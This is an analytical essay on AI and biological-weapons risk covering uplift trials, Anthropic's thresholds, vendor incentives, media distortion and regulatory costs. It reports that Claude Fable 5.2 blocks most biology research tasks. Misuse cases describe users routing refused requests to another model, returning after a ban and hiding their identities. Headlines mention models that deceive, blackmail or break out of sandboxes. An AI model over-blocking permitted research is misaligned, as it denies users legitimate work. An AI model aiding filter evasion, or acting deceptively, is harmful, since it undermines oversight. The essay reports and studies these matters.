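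Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit group of major AI developers, along with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention charity. This was apparently the trial by Hong and colleagues, whose paper lists the Forum and Sentinel Bio as funders. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025.

The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks of experience with the main laboratory techniques. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without human guidance. The lab work used harmless materials to simulate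 making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

Hong and colleagues found that the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This means the data fit reasonably well with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters, having no effect, or more than doubling it. If just two more people with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 1.2, a higher success rate with AI than without it.

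The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the outside experts and forecasters they surveyed had also expected many more successes. The low numbers reduced the trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from about 7% to 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would still have been only 73%. So although the trial is good evidence against a very large effect, it is poor evidence against a modest one.

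Other measures suggest a modest effect. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across four of the tasks, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The true figure probably lies between 0.74 and 2.62, with an 85.5% chance that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the core tasks, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. Even the top of the range is slightly below the 2.8× that Anthropic considered acceptable, though the two figures measure different things.

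Small gains can compound over a long project. If five independent steps all had to succeed, and AI made each one 1.4 times as likely to do so, the project would be more than five times as likely to succeed. The trial showed no sign of this, since its estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32. But a real weapons project would have many more steps, and the trial left out some of the hardest, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

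The trial also showed why the models' high test scores had not translated into capable novices. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. However, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so better training in using AI might have improved the results.

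The trial began with Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. By December 2026 vendors had released several generations of stronger models, so the low success rates of summer 2025 may no longer apply. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. But stronger models do not necessarily make novices more capable, because someone still has to do the physical work. Testing whether they do would require another laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues describe such trials as rare and say most of the others involved ten people or fewer or lasted only a short time.

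### Anthropic's thresholds in autumn 2026

Anthropic now separates the dangers from novices and experts more clearly. Its CB-1 threshold covers help with existing chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. In November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

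For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams of specialists a difficult research problem and up to 16 hours to work on it with the model. One problem concerned viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare-earth elements. The blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. However, no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were or cited research that was only loosely relevant.

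These results show that the model saves experts time, but the estimate of how much relies on the opinions of graders and participants. Hong and colleagues' trial gives reason to be cautious about such opinions. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 is also hard to check. Thezvi agreed with it but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have changed its mind, and doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous model, found that the case relied mostly on exercises in which people judged the model's performance. The most recent automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated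 from May.

Anthropic also reworded the threshold during 2026. CB-2 had referred to a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the new version requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it may be one, but the new wording describes a more capable model, which would be convenient for a company that did not want to cross the threshold. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list an "updated threshold" for such weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy.

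Safeguards drive away some customers, so AI companies have a commercial incentive to report less biological danger. Claude Fable 5.2, the general-use version of Mythos 5.2, still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said it had reduced biology blocks by about 40% from the previous version while keeping the safeguards just as robust. Organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos model through a life sciences verification programme.

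### The five cases of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic added a different kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support the development of biological weapons:

- A platform that resold access to AI models served dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists with civilian or military ties. Anthropic's filter blocked a grant application for work that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The platform's developer sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.
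- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the uplift to be limited.
- A customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to write an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. It took about an hour, and the filter did not intervene because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.
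- A researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to build a collection of venom molecules and a system for improving them. The stated aim was new medicines, but the same tools could produce harmful compounds.
- Another researcher redesigned toxins under a national programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

All five involved attempts to hide who was using the model or people in regions where Anthropic does not offer its services. Anthropic withheld technical details and the names of the institutions and countries. It did not claim that the scientists meant any harm.

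The cases are good evidence that trained researchers want these models enough to evade restrictions. They are much weaker evidence of uplift, because there is no comparison with what the same people could have done without Claude. They also involve scientists with laboratories and funding, so they show very little about the novices the 2025 safeguards were meant to stop. The cases were also not typical. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

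Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling examples" (The New York Times, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). A user on X complained that nobody could verify them, according to The National (2026). The complaint is largely fair, since the evidence consists of Anthropic's own records. But Anthropic shared its findings on the first case with other AI companies and with governments, which may be able to check parts of them.

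Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. It runs such a programme, so the conclusion suits its business. But the report includes details that a company interested only in advertising would probably have left out. The developer of the first platform regained access within days of being banned and used Claude to write much of the code for sending blocked requests elsewhere. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic's filter hardly interfered.

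### Whether vendors find more danger than outsiders

If commercial interest made vendors exaggerate biological risk, their own studies should find more danger than studies by others. The table starts with the studies that vendors paid for and ran themselves.

| Study | Who paid for it or ran it | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI paid for it and ran it | 100 people, written tasks | Small gains, not significant |
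| Anthropic, laboratory trial, 2024 | Anthropic paid for it and ran it | 8 people, basic laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, planning trial, 2025 | Anthropic paid for it and ran it; Deloitte graded the plans | Groups of 8 to 10, up to two days | Uplift of 2.53× for Claude Opus 4 |
| Anthropic, expert exercise, 2026, quoted by thezvi | Anthropic paid for it and ran it | 32 specialists, up to 16 hours with Mythos 5.2 | Large estimated time savings, low feasibility |
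| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation paid; Active Site ran it | 153 novices, eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% success with AI, 6.6% without |
| RAND, 2024 | RAND ran it | 12 teams, 80 hours each, attack plans | No significant difference |
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio wrote it | Difficult questions about laboratory problems | Leading models beat the experts' 22.1% |

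A vendor reported the largest measured uplift, but vendors also ran two of the studies that found little or no uplift and helped fund the trial that best supports the sceptics' case. The knowledge test on which models beat experts was developed outside the vendors, although SecureBio, which worked on it, has also developed tests with Anthropic.

Hong and colleagues' trial is not fully independent either. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication, and staff from six AI companies helped with the study design. However, the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, and the researchers registered their main measure before the work began, which made it harder to replace an unwelcome result with a more favourable one.

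The most useful comparison is between Anthropic's planning trial, which found an uplift of 2.53×, and the Hong trial, which found no significant difference. Claude Opus 4 was available in both with its safeguards off, so the age of the models cannot explain the different results.

Differences in method can explain much of the difference between the two results. Anthropic's graders gave partial credit for an incomplete plan, while Hong and colleagues' main measure counted only people who completed every core task. When Hong and colleagues looked at partial progress, they also found an advantage for AI. Language models are good at writing plans, but they cannot handle cells or equipment. Time may also matter, since a two-day limit favors anything that speeds people up, while eight weeks gives those without AI time to catch up.

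This does not fully clear Anthropic, because a vendor chooses its own method. A company that wanted an alarming number would choose a planning trial, but so would a company that needed an answer before releasing its next model, since a laboratory trial takes months. One vendor trial and one partly vendor-funded trial are too few to separate the funder's effect from the method's. An independent evaluator could separate them by repeating the planning trial with Anthropic's grading scheme and a current model.

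Ho and Berg were more worried about the opposite bias. They argued that AI companies have a reason to test too little or understate danger, because a worrying result can bring extra safeguards and delay. In their 2025 review, they counted ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They found less from Google DeepMind and Meta, and nothing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Anthropic has published reassuring findings as well as alarming ones. It said that Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise make such weapons.

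The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) shows a similar imbalance. Its table of seven companies lists only Anthropic as having run a trial that measured uplift in people. The table appears to cover only the companies' latest models at the time, since OpenAI and Meta had run such trials on earlier ones. Most of the public evidence of danger therefore came from the company that tested most, and the lack of published results from the others did not show whether their models were safer.

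## How commercial stakes shape biological-risk claims in public debate

Most people meet a claim about AI and biological weapons in a headline or an open letter, long after it left the study behind it. The wording often changes on the way. Some changes suit a company with something to sell, while others only make a better headline. A reader can find out which by tracing the claim back:

1. Find the earliest document that contains the measurement. Write down what the researchers measured, in whom, and what they compared it with.
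2. Collect the later versions, put them in order of date and copy out the exact sentence from each.
3. Mark the first version that lacks an important limit. The limit may be a date, a condition, a word such as "might" or "many", or the difference between answering a question and doing the work.
4. Find out who left the limit out, and whether that person gains from the change.

### From a virology test to "too easy"

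The claim that AI outperforms PhD-level virologists almost certainly comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), because the June 2026 letter makes the same comparison as the test, with virologists "in their own domains of expertise". AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the research, describes the test. Fifty-seven virologists helped write 322 questions, many about problems from their own experiments. Experts then answered questions from their own sub-fields that they had not written or reviewed. OpenAI's o3 scored in the 95th percentile of these experts, and the older GPT-4o scored higher than 53% of them.

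The same commentary makes the boldest inference in the chain, that the probability of a deliberate release would grow "by orders of magnitude". It reasons that only a few hundred people from top virology programmes had the relevant skills, and that language models could now give those skills to hundreds of millions. This follows only if people acquire whatever skill a model shows on a test. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives reason to doubt that. Novices with access to AI models, including o3, were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without it.

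Journalists had already begun to blur the difference between answering questions about laboratory work and doing it. In *New Lab Partner*, Chow (2025) reported for TIME that models outperformed virologists "in problem-solving in wet labs", where people handle samples and chemicals. The models had only answered questions about such work. OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), a machine-written entry in an AI incident monitor, mentions tests in its summary but not in its title.

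The letter that FAI helped to organise a year later was more careful. Its signatories wrote that AI systems outperform virologists "on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures", but immediately added that the evidence about today's threat was "genuinely mixed" and that the erosion of knowledge barriers was "a real possibility". They could have specified that AI beats most virologists, not all. Wormuth, one of the signatories, wrote "many" virologists the next day, but she also changed "procedures" to "skills", which sounds more like hands-on work.

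Press coverage of the letter varied. Quartz kept the limit to laboratory questions and softened the claim, reporting that AI could "match" virologists on them. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* put amateurs in the headline, although the letter's sentence about virologists does not mention them. In the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, the executives warned that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons", and the article left out the sentence about mixed evidence. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Google alertam EUA sobre risco de armas biológicas* (2026) quoted from the sentences just before and after that one. A week later, Williams's *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* (2026) attributed to the executives a claim they had not made in the letter.

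The strongest versions therefore came from news outlets, which profit from attention whether or not anyone buys a model. Vendors may still have benefited from the exaggeration, but the text their chief executives signed does not contain it.

### From "could not rule out" to "significantly higher risk"

The second claim began with Claude Opus 4, which showed an uplift of 2.53× in a planning trial. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model required the stricter safeguards, but "could not rule out the need" for them. Those safeguards are required for models that can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

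"Could not rule out" describes the state of the evidence. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy requires the stricter safeguards unless the company has determined that a model is far enough below the threshold. A model can therefore trigger them because it is dangerous or because the tests were inconclusive. After launching its previous model, Anthropic had also decided to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to practise using them before they were required, and it reserved the right to remove them later.

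In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo interviewed Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, for TIME. Kaplan said that someone could try to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and that Anthropic's modelling suggested this might be possible. Later in the article, he said that the company was not "claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". The two statements are compatible, because Kaplan was describing a worst case that Anthropic was not certain about. But the first statement is more vivid and easier to repeat, and *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted it as "striking".

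Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) then reported that Anthropic had classified the model as Level 3, "meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk'". It had been uncertain whether the model was dangerous, but the article stated that it was. The article also linked the classification to both nuclear and biological weapons. The threshold covers both, but the new filters initially covered only biological weapons.

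Claims do not always get stronger over time. Exame wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had activated the protections "as a precaution", the same reason the company had given a year earlier.

### What Amodei told the Senate in 2023

AI vendors warned Congress about biological risks well before these tests. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) described a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts of whether AI could supply knowledge missing from textbooks and Google. They found that models could already fill in some of the difficult steps towards a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably".

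Amodei then extrapolated to the systems expected "in 2-3 years". He saw a "substantial risk" that, without suitable guardrails, AI could by then "fill in all the missing pieces". His testimony is dated 25 July 2023, so the forecast period ran from July 2025 to July 2026.

Amodei based his expectation of rapid progress on three trends in computing:

*yearly growth = growth in number of chips × growth in chip speed × growth in algorithmic efficiency*

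Amodei put growth in the number of chips used to train a model at 2 to 5 times a year, with chip speed doubling every one to two years and efficiency doubling every year. Multiplying these rates gives growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or at least 32 times over two years and at most 8,000 times over three. To extend this forecast about computing to weapons, he also had to assume that the missing pieces were mostly knowledge, and that poor laboratory skills would not stop the people who acquired it.

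The condition disappeared almost immediately, apparently because Amodei dropped it himself. Fox News quoted him as saying that AI might supply whatever was missing, "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". The sentence did not mention guardrails. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* shortened the forecast of two to three years to "as little as two years". In 2026, Exame introduced the forecast as earlier testimony. A reader who does not know that it dates from 2023 will count the two to three years from 2026 and conclude that the danger is due in 2028 or 2029.

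The forecast was right that models would soon have much more of the relevant knowledge, since leading models had passed the experts' score on VCT before the period began. The evidence does not support its stronger claim, that AI would fill in *all* the missing pieces. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, run around the start of the period with safety filters switched off, the models still often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. However, that result does not cover the stronger models of 2026. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for help with existing weapons.

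The absence of a known AI-assisted attack does not refute Amodei's forecast either. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards in 2025, so the condition he attached to his forecast was only partly met. He also gave no probability, and a "substantial risk" can be real even if the harm never occurs. A fair verdict is that he was right about the direction, but the full forecast remains unproven.

Anthropic's later statements are more cautious than the testimony. The company had found five cases of suspicious research but did not take them as evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude", as quoted by Bettelheim and Owens (2026) in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*. They also report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to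 three years. Amodei gave the same two-to-three-year horizon three years earlier. Because the question combined the present with the future, the result doesn't show how many experts thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk.

### The 2023 dispute over open-weight models

Amodei offered senators a private briefing on Anthropic's biology study, but the public could not check its findings. This became one of the complaints in a dispute that began the same year. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper that 1a3orn described as arguing for a ban on powerful open-weight language models.

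1a3orn concluded that none of the citations was good evidence for a ban. The best were statements from Anthropic, based on data that nobody outside the company could see. The rest led back to one experiment with no control group, so the long list of references gave only "an illusion of evidence".

The lack of a control group matters because uplift is the difference between what people can do with a model and what they can do without one. In one early study, three groups of three or four students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents "widely accessible". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* later pointed out that they had not tested how far people could get with ordinary internet sources.

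Another argument arose in a discussion of *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant…*. A critic cited the researchers' statement that an altered version of Meta's Llama 2 could guide a user in 30 minutes "if that user can recognize and ignore inaccurate responses". The critic objected that someone who can do that already knows the answer. One of the researchers replied that the paper's central claim was not about what current models such as Llama 2 enabled.

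Some people who worried about the danger accepted much of the criticism. A reply to 1a3orn's *Propaganda or Science* on the forum LessWrong agreed that current models did not seem very helpful to bioterrorists and that the research was "unfortunately biased", but argued that the essay exaggerated in places and understated the case for risk.

The dispute also concerned funding. In a discussion of *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism*, a commenter pointed to the charge that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, was funding low-quality science, either because it supervised its grants badly or because it was deliberately paying for propaganda. The commenter was not sure the charge was right. Weak citations cannot settle it, because they fit both explanations and also the more ordinary one that the field was new and had few experiments to cite.

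The 2024 trials by RAND and OpenAI included the control groups that earlier studies lacked and found no significant gain, so 1a3orn was right about the evidence on the models of the time. The other side mainly feared that later open-weight models would be dangerous, which those trials could not test.

Some of the later argument is easier to check because it uses explicit numbers, which a sceptic can dispute without guessing at anyone's motives. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly would kill around 100,000 people a year on average. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the post assumes killed about 30 million people. Raising the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points would cause an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so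 an average of 100,000 would require a rise of about 0.33 points or a deadlier pandemic. The post calls the estimate "quite uncertain" and notes that it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

### Who gains from which answer

Vendors of closed models gain when open-weight models look dangerous, and Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony tended to present them that way. He warned that bad actors might repurpose open-weight models once they became powerful enough. He also argued that "the danger and the solution to the danger are often coupled", which also justifies a company like Anthropic in building the most advanced models. But he told the senators that new models should have to pass safety tests before release and that this might slow AI development substantially, which would have cost Anthropic money too.

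Open-weight developers gain from the opposite answer, but the split between closed and open is less clear in biology than in the chatbot market. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most specialised biological design tools are open-source and lack guardrails, and quotes a researcher who expects general AI agents to run such tools for their users. A closed model might then run an open biological tool, so a vendor that warned only about open-weight language models would leave out part of the problem.

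Biological risk affects chip sellers and investors mostly through government policy. A rule for DNA sellers would cost Nvidia nothing, but a limit on training large models would reduce its sales. An industry-funded think tank has a less direct stake, since its donors may gain from lighter rules and it may want to keep their funding.

A vendor can also gain from someone else's warning. In September 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) quoted an AI safety expert who feared "a 'Mythos' moment" for biology. Anthropic's product had become shorthand for a sudden jump in dangerous ability, which is bad publicity but also a strong endorsement of the product's abilities.

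### Two sceptical publications

In 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*. ITIF argued that experts had made an "about-face" on biological risk from language models, and that policymakers should learn from this not to regulate too early. The article names no funders, so a reader would have to look them up before deciding whether ITIF had a conflict of interest.

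ITIF treated Amodei's forecast more fairly than some newspapers did, because it kept the condition about guardrails. But it countered his prediction about the models of 2025 and 2026 with tests of models from 2023, which could not refute it. It also shortened a quotation from the US commission on biotechnology, which had written, "At this time, LLMs do not significantly increase the risk" of someone creating a bioweapon. ITIF left out "At this time", which helped its argument by removing the date from a finding about January 2024. Its quotation from RAND did keep the words "current generation", so an attentive reader could have noticed the limit.

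ITIF's recommendation to strengthen biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses has held up better than its account of the evidence. Mandatory DNA screening is one such rule, and the AI vendors ITIF had criticised for alarmism endorsed it two years later.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* appeared as a preprint in December 2024 and at an academic conference in June 2025. Four of the published version's 13 authors worked for AI vendors that release open-weight models: three at Cohere, including the first and last authors, and one at Mistral. The other nine came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. The paper lists everyone's employer, but its acknowledgments name no funder.

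Two of its recommendations would suit the vendors. It advises policymakers to concentrate on AI built for biology "rather than all general purpose AI models", which Cohere and Mistral mainly sell. It also advises against mandating assessments that lack scientific rigour, and vendors would have to pay for those assessments. Both are defensible on scientific grounds. The paper also keeps the words "At this time" when quoting the biotechnology commission, and warns readers not to take its findings as a dismissal of the danger.

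The paper overstates its case in one place. A table's title states that all three studies comparing AI with the internet found a non-significant increase in risk, but for one of them, Anthropic's test of Claude 3, the table lists "minor uplift" with unclear statistical significance. The conclusion about specialised biological tools also needs updating. According to the paper, the shortcomings of these tools limited the danger, but in August 2026 a Stanford team reported designing a synthetic virus with generative AI, according to Bettelheim and Owens.

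According to the paper, Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, took part in all three studies that compared AI with the internet, including the RAND and OpenAI trials that sceptics often cite. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024 and a year later graded the Anthropic trial that found the largest uplift. This overlap complicates the suspicion that vendors hire consultants to produce alarming results.

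Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and Anthropic comes from where each side puts the burden of proof. The review's conclusion opens with a quotation attributed to Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By that standard, whoever warns of danger has to demonstrate it. Anthropic's policy requires the company to demonstrate that a model is safe enough. After the same inconclusive trial, one side can therefore correctly write that the evidence does not support the concern, and the other that the evidence cannot rule the danger out. Each rule also suits some of the people who apply it. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the review, later signed the June 2026 letter. He could do so partly because its wording did not require him to accept that the danger was already here.

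### Why a vendor might understate the danger

A warning about biological risk from a product already on sale can be expensive for the company selling it. Under the policy Anthropic followed in 2025, a model that crossed the threshold had to wait until the stricter safeguards were ready, and customers might leave in the meantime. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan told Perrigo. The policy was voluntary, and Anthropic judged its own compliance.

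The safeguards cost money even when they are ready on time. Anthropic acknowledged that its filters use extra computing and block some legitimate requests. Kaplan explained that the company did not try to stop every misuse. It concentrated on biological weapons that could cause a pandemic, the most destructive kind, rather than on others that might still kill people. Perrigo adds that the company was trying not to make Claude less helpful than its rivals. This is some of the clearest evidence that commercial pressure affects how a vendor handles biological risk, and it suggests that the pressure is to do less about that risk.

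Liability also gives companies a reason to stay silent. If someone used a model in an attack, the victims' lawyers would look for proof that the company had known about the danger. They would probably look first for a published test showing substantial uplift, which a company that never ran the test would not have.

Ho and Berg found no biological evaluations for four companies, three of which (Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) release open-weight models. An alarming result would be especially awkward for these three, because they cannot recall a model after releasing it. Mistral's silence is striking because one of its employees was about to publish a paper, with co-authors at other organizations, on how weak the evidence of biological risk was.

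Disclosure can also shrink as models improve. The biological-risk section for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini appeared substantially shorter than those for the company's earlier o1 and o3-mini, according to Ho and Berg. Outside tests only partly make up for this. RAND had examined more than 30 models, but some outside evaluators did not name the models they tested, so nobody could use those results to check a particular company's claims.

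### False statements and selective emphasis

Selective emphasis can consist entirely of true statements, with the speaker choosing those that help their case and leaving out the rest. It is harder to prove than a false statement because it usually shows only when someone compares what the same speaker said on different occasions.

In April 2026, The New York Times reported that several chatbots had given biosecurity experts detailed answers about turning pathogens into weapons. SFist's account of the report quotes the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, who said that one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The chatbot's company added safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing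 risks and promised stronger safeguards. In June, Relman and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a letter warning that AI might erode the knowledge barriers to biological weapons.

The vendors' two positions can both be true, since the response was about particular answers from existing products and the letter was mostly about the future. But the emphasis followed their interests. They were reassuring when a newspaper examined products on sale, and more worried when the subject was AI in general and the proposed duty would fall on DNA sellers. Anthropic's response may also conflict with Amodei's testimony that models could supply some knowledge that was not on Google or in textbooks, but only someone who had seen both sets of answers could tell.

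Anthropic did not always follow this pattern. Kaplan talked about pandemics on the day Claude Opus 4 went on sale. At the company's conference that same day, Jan Leike, the head of its safety work, told Axios, "I think we ended up in a really good spot". A journalist could have quoted Anthropic staff accurately in either an alarming or a reassuring article.

None of the vendor statements traced here is demonstrably false. In this record, vendors and ITIF both choose what to emphasize selectively, in opposite directions. The clearest false statement is the headline about bioweapons "getting too easy to make", which attributes to technology leaders a claim that is not in their letter.

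## Would the rules AI companies propose shut out their rivals?

Companies that warn lawmakers about a danger often help to write the rule that follows. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal regulation of AI, and by October Anthropic was showing congressional offices a draft bill. Critics make two nearly opposite accusations against such plans. One is that the rules would cost so much that only large companies could afford to obey them. The other is that they would be too weak to trouble anyone and would mainly replace stricter state laws. The wording of a proposal usually shows which accusation fits it better, and five questions bring out most of what matters:

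- Which developers does the rule cover?
- What does it cost to comply, and does a larger company pay more?
- Who sets the tests? A company has a head start if the law requires a test that it already runs.
- Who picks the evaluator, and who pays?
- Which state laws would the rule override, and are they stricter?

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. He gave no figure for that level, so it was unclear who would need a licence. Opponents saw the proposal as an attempt to lock out competitors, although he also said that the rules should not slow down small companies or open-source projects.

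### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Suppose that a rule costs every developer it covers $5 million a year in tests, reports and fees for an outside evaluator. The burden depends on the size of the company:

*burden = yearly compliance cost ÷ yearly revenue*

If complying with the rules cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.05% of it, and a start-up with $10 million would pay 50%, which would probably put it out of business. The $5 million is a made-up figure, and good public measurements of the real cost are lacking, so the table also shows a cost of $50 million.

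| Yearly revenue | Burden if the rule costs $5 million | Burden if it costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 500% |
| $100 million | 5% | 50% |
| $500 million | 1% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| $68 billion (Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026) | 0.007% | 0.07% |

The only evidence on real costs is indirect. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* calls an Illinois law that requires the largest developers to hire outside auditors "not a particularly burdensome bill", and takes the support of OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that they do not expect it to be onerous. That inference is reasonable for those two companies, but their support is weak evidence about the burden on a company with a hundredth of their revenue, which would pay a hundred times as large a share of its revenue for the same audit.

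Lawmakers can protect start-ups by exempting every company below a certain size. If the threshold is $500 million in revenue, no company in the first two rows of the table pays anything. But a company that crosses the threshold takes on the full cost of compliance at once. One that grows from $499 million to $501 million gains $2 million in sales and takes on $5 million in costs. If it keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar, it needs $12.5 million in new sales to cover that cost. A company that doubles its revenue every year would get there in about two weeks. If compliance cost $50 million, it would need $125 million in new sales, or about four months of growth. The sudden cost therefore matters mostly to companies that have stopped growing, unless compliance turns out to be very expensive.

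### Whom Anthropic's framework covers

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed duties only for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up below both financial thresholds would be exempt, however large its model. A company with no sales and a billion-dollar research budget would have to comply, but spending $5 million on compliance would take only 0.5% of that budget. These thresholds are hard to reconcile with the accusation that Anthropic wants to exclude newcomers.

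Developers above the line would have to publish a safety framework, a system card for each major new model and a risk report every six months. They would also have to report serious incidents to the government within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator. Anthropic already publishes all three kinds of document, so it would have less new work to do than a competitor starting from nothing. This resembles Dickinson's warning that large companies tend to turn their own habits into everyone's legal standard. It also fits the record in the states, where, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. But the competitors that would have to catch up are themselves very large, so Anthropic's head start gives it some advantage but is not much of a barrier to them.

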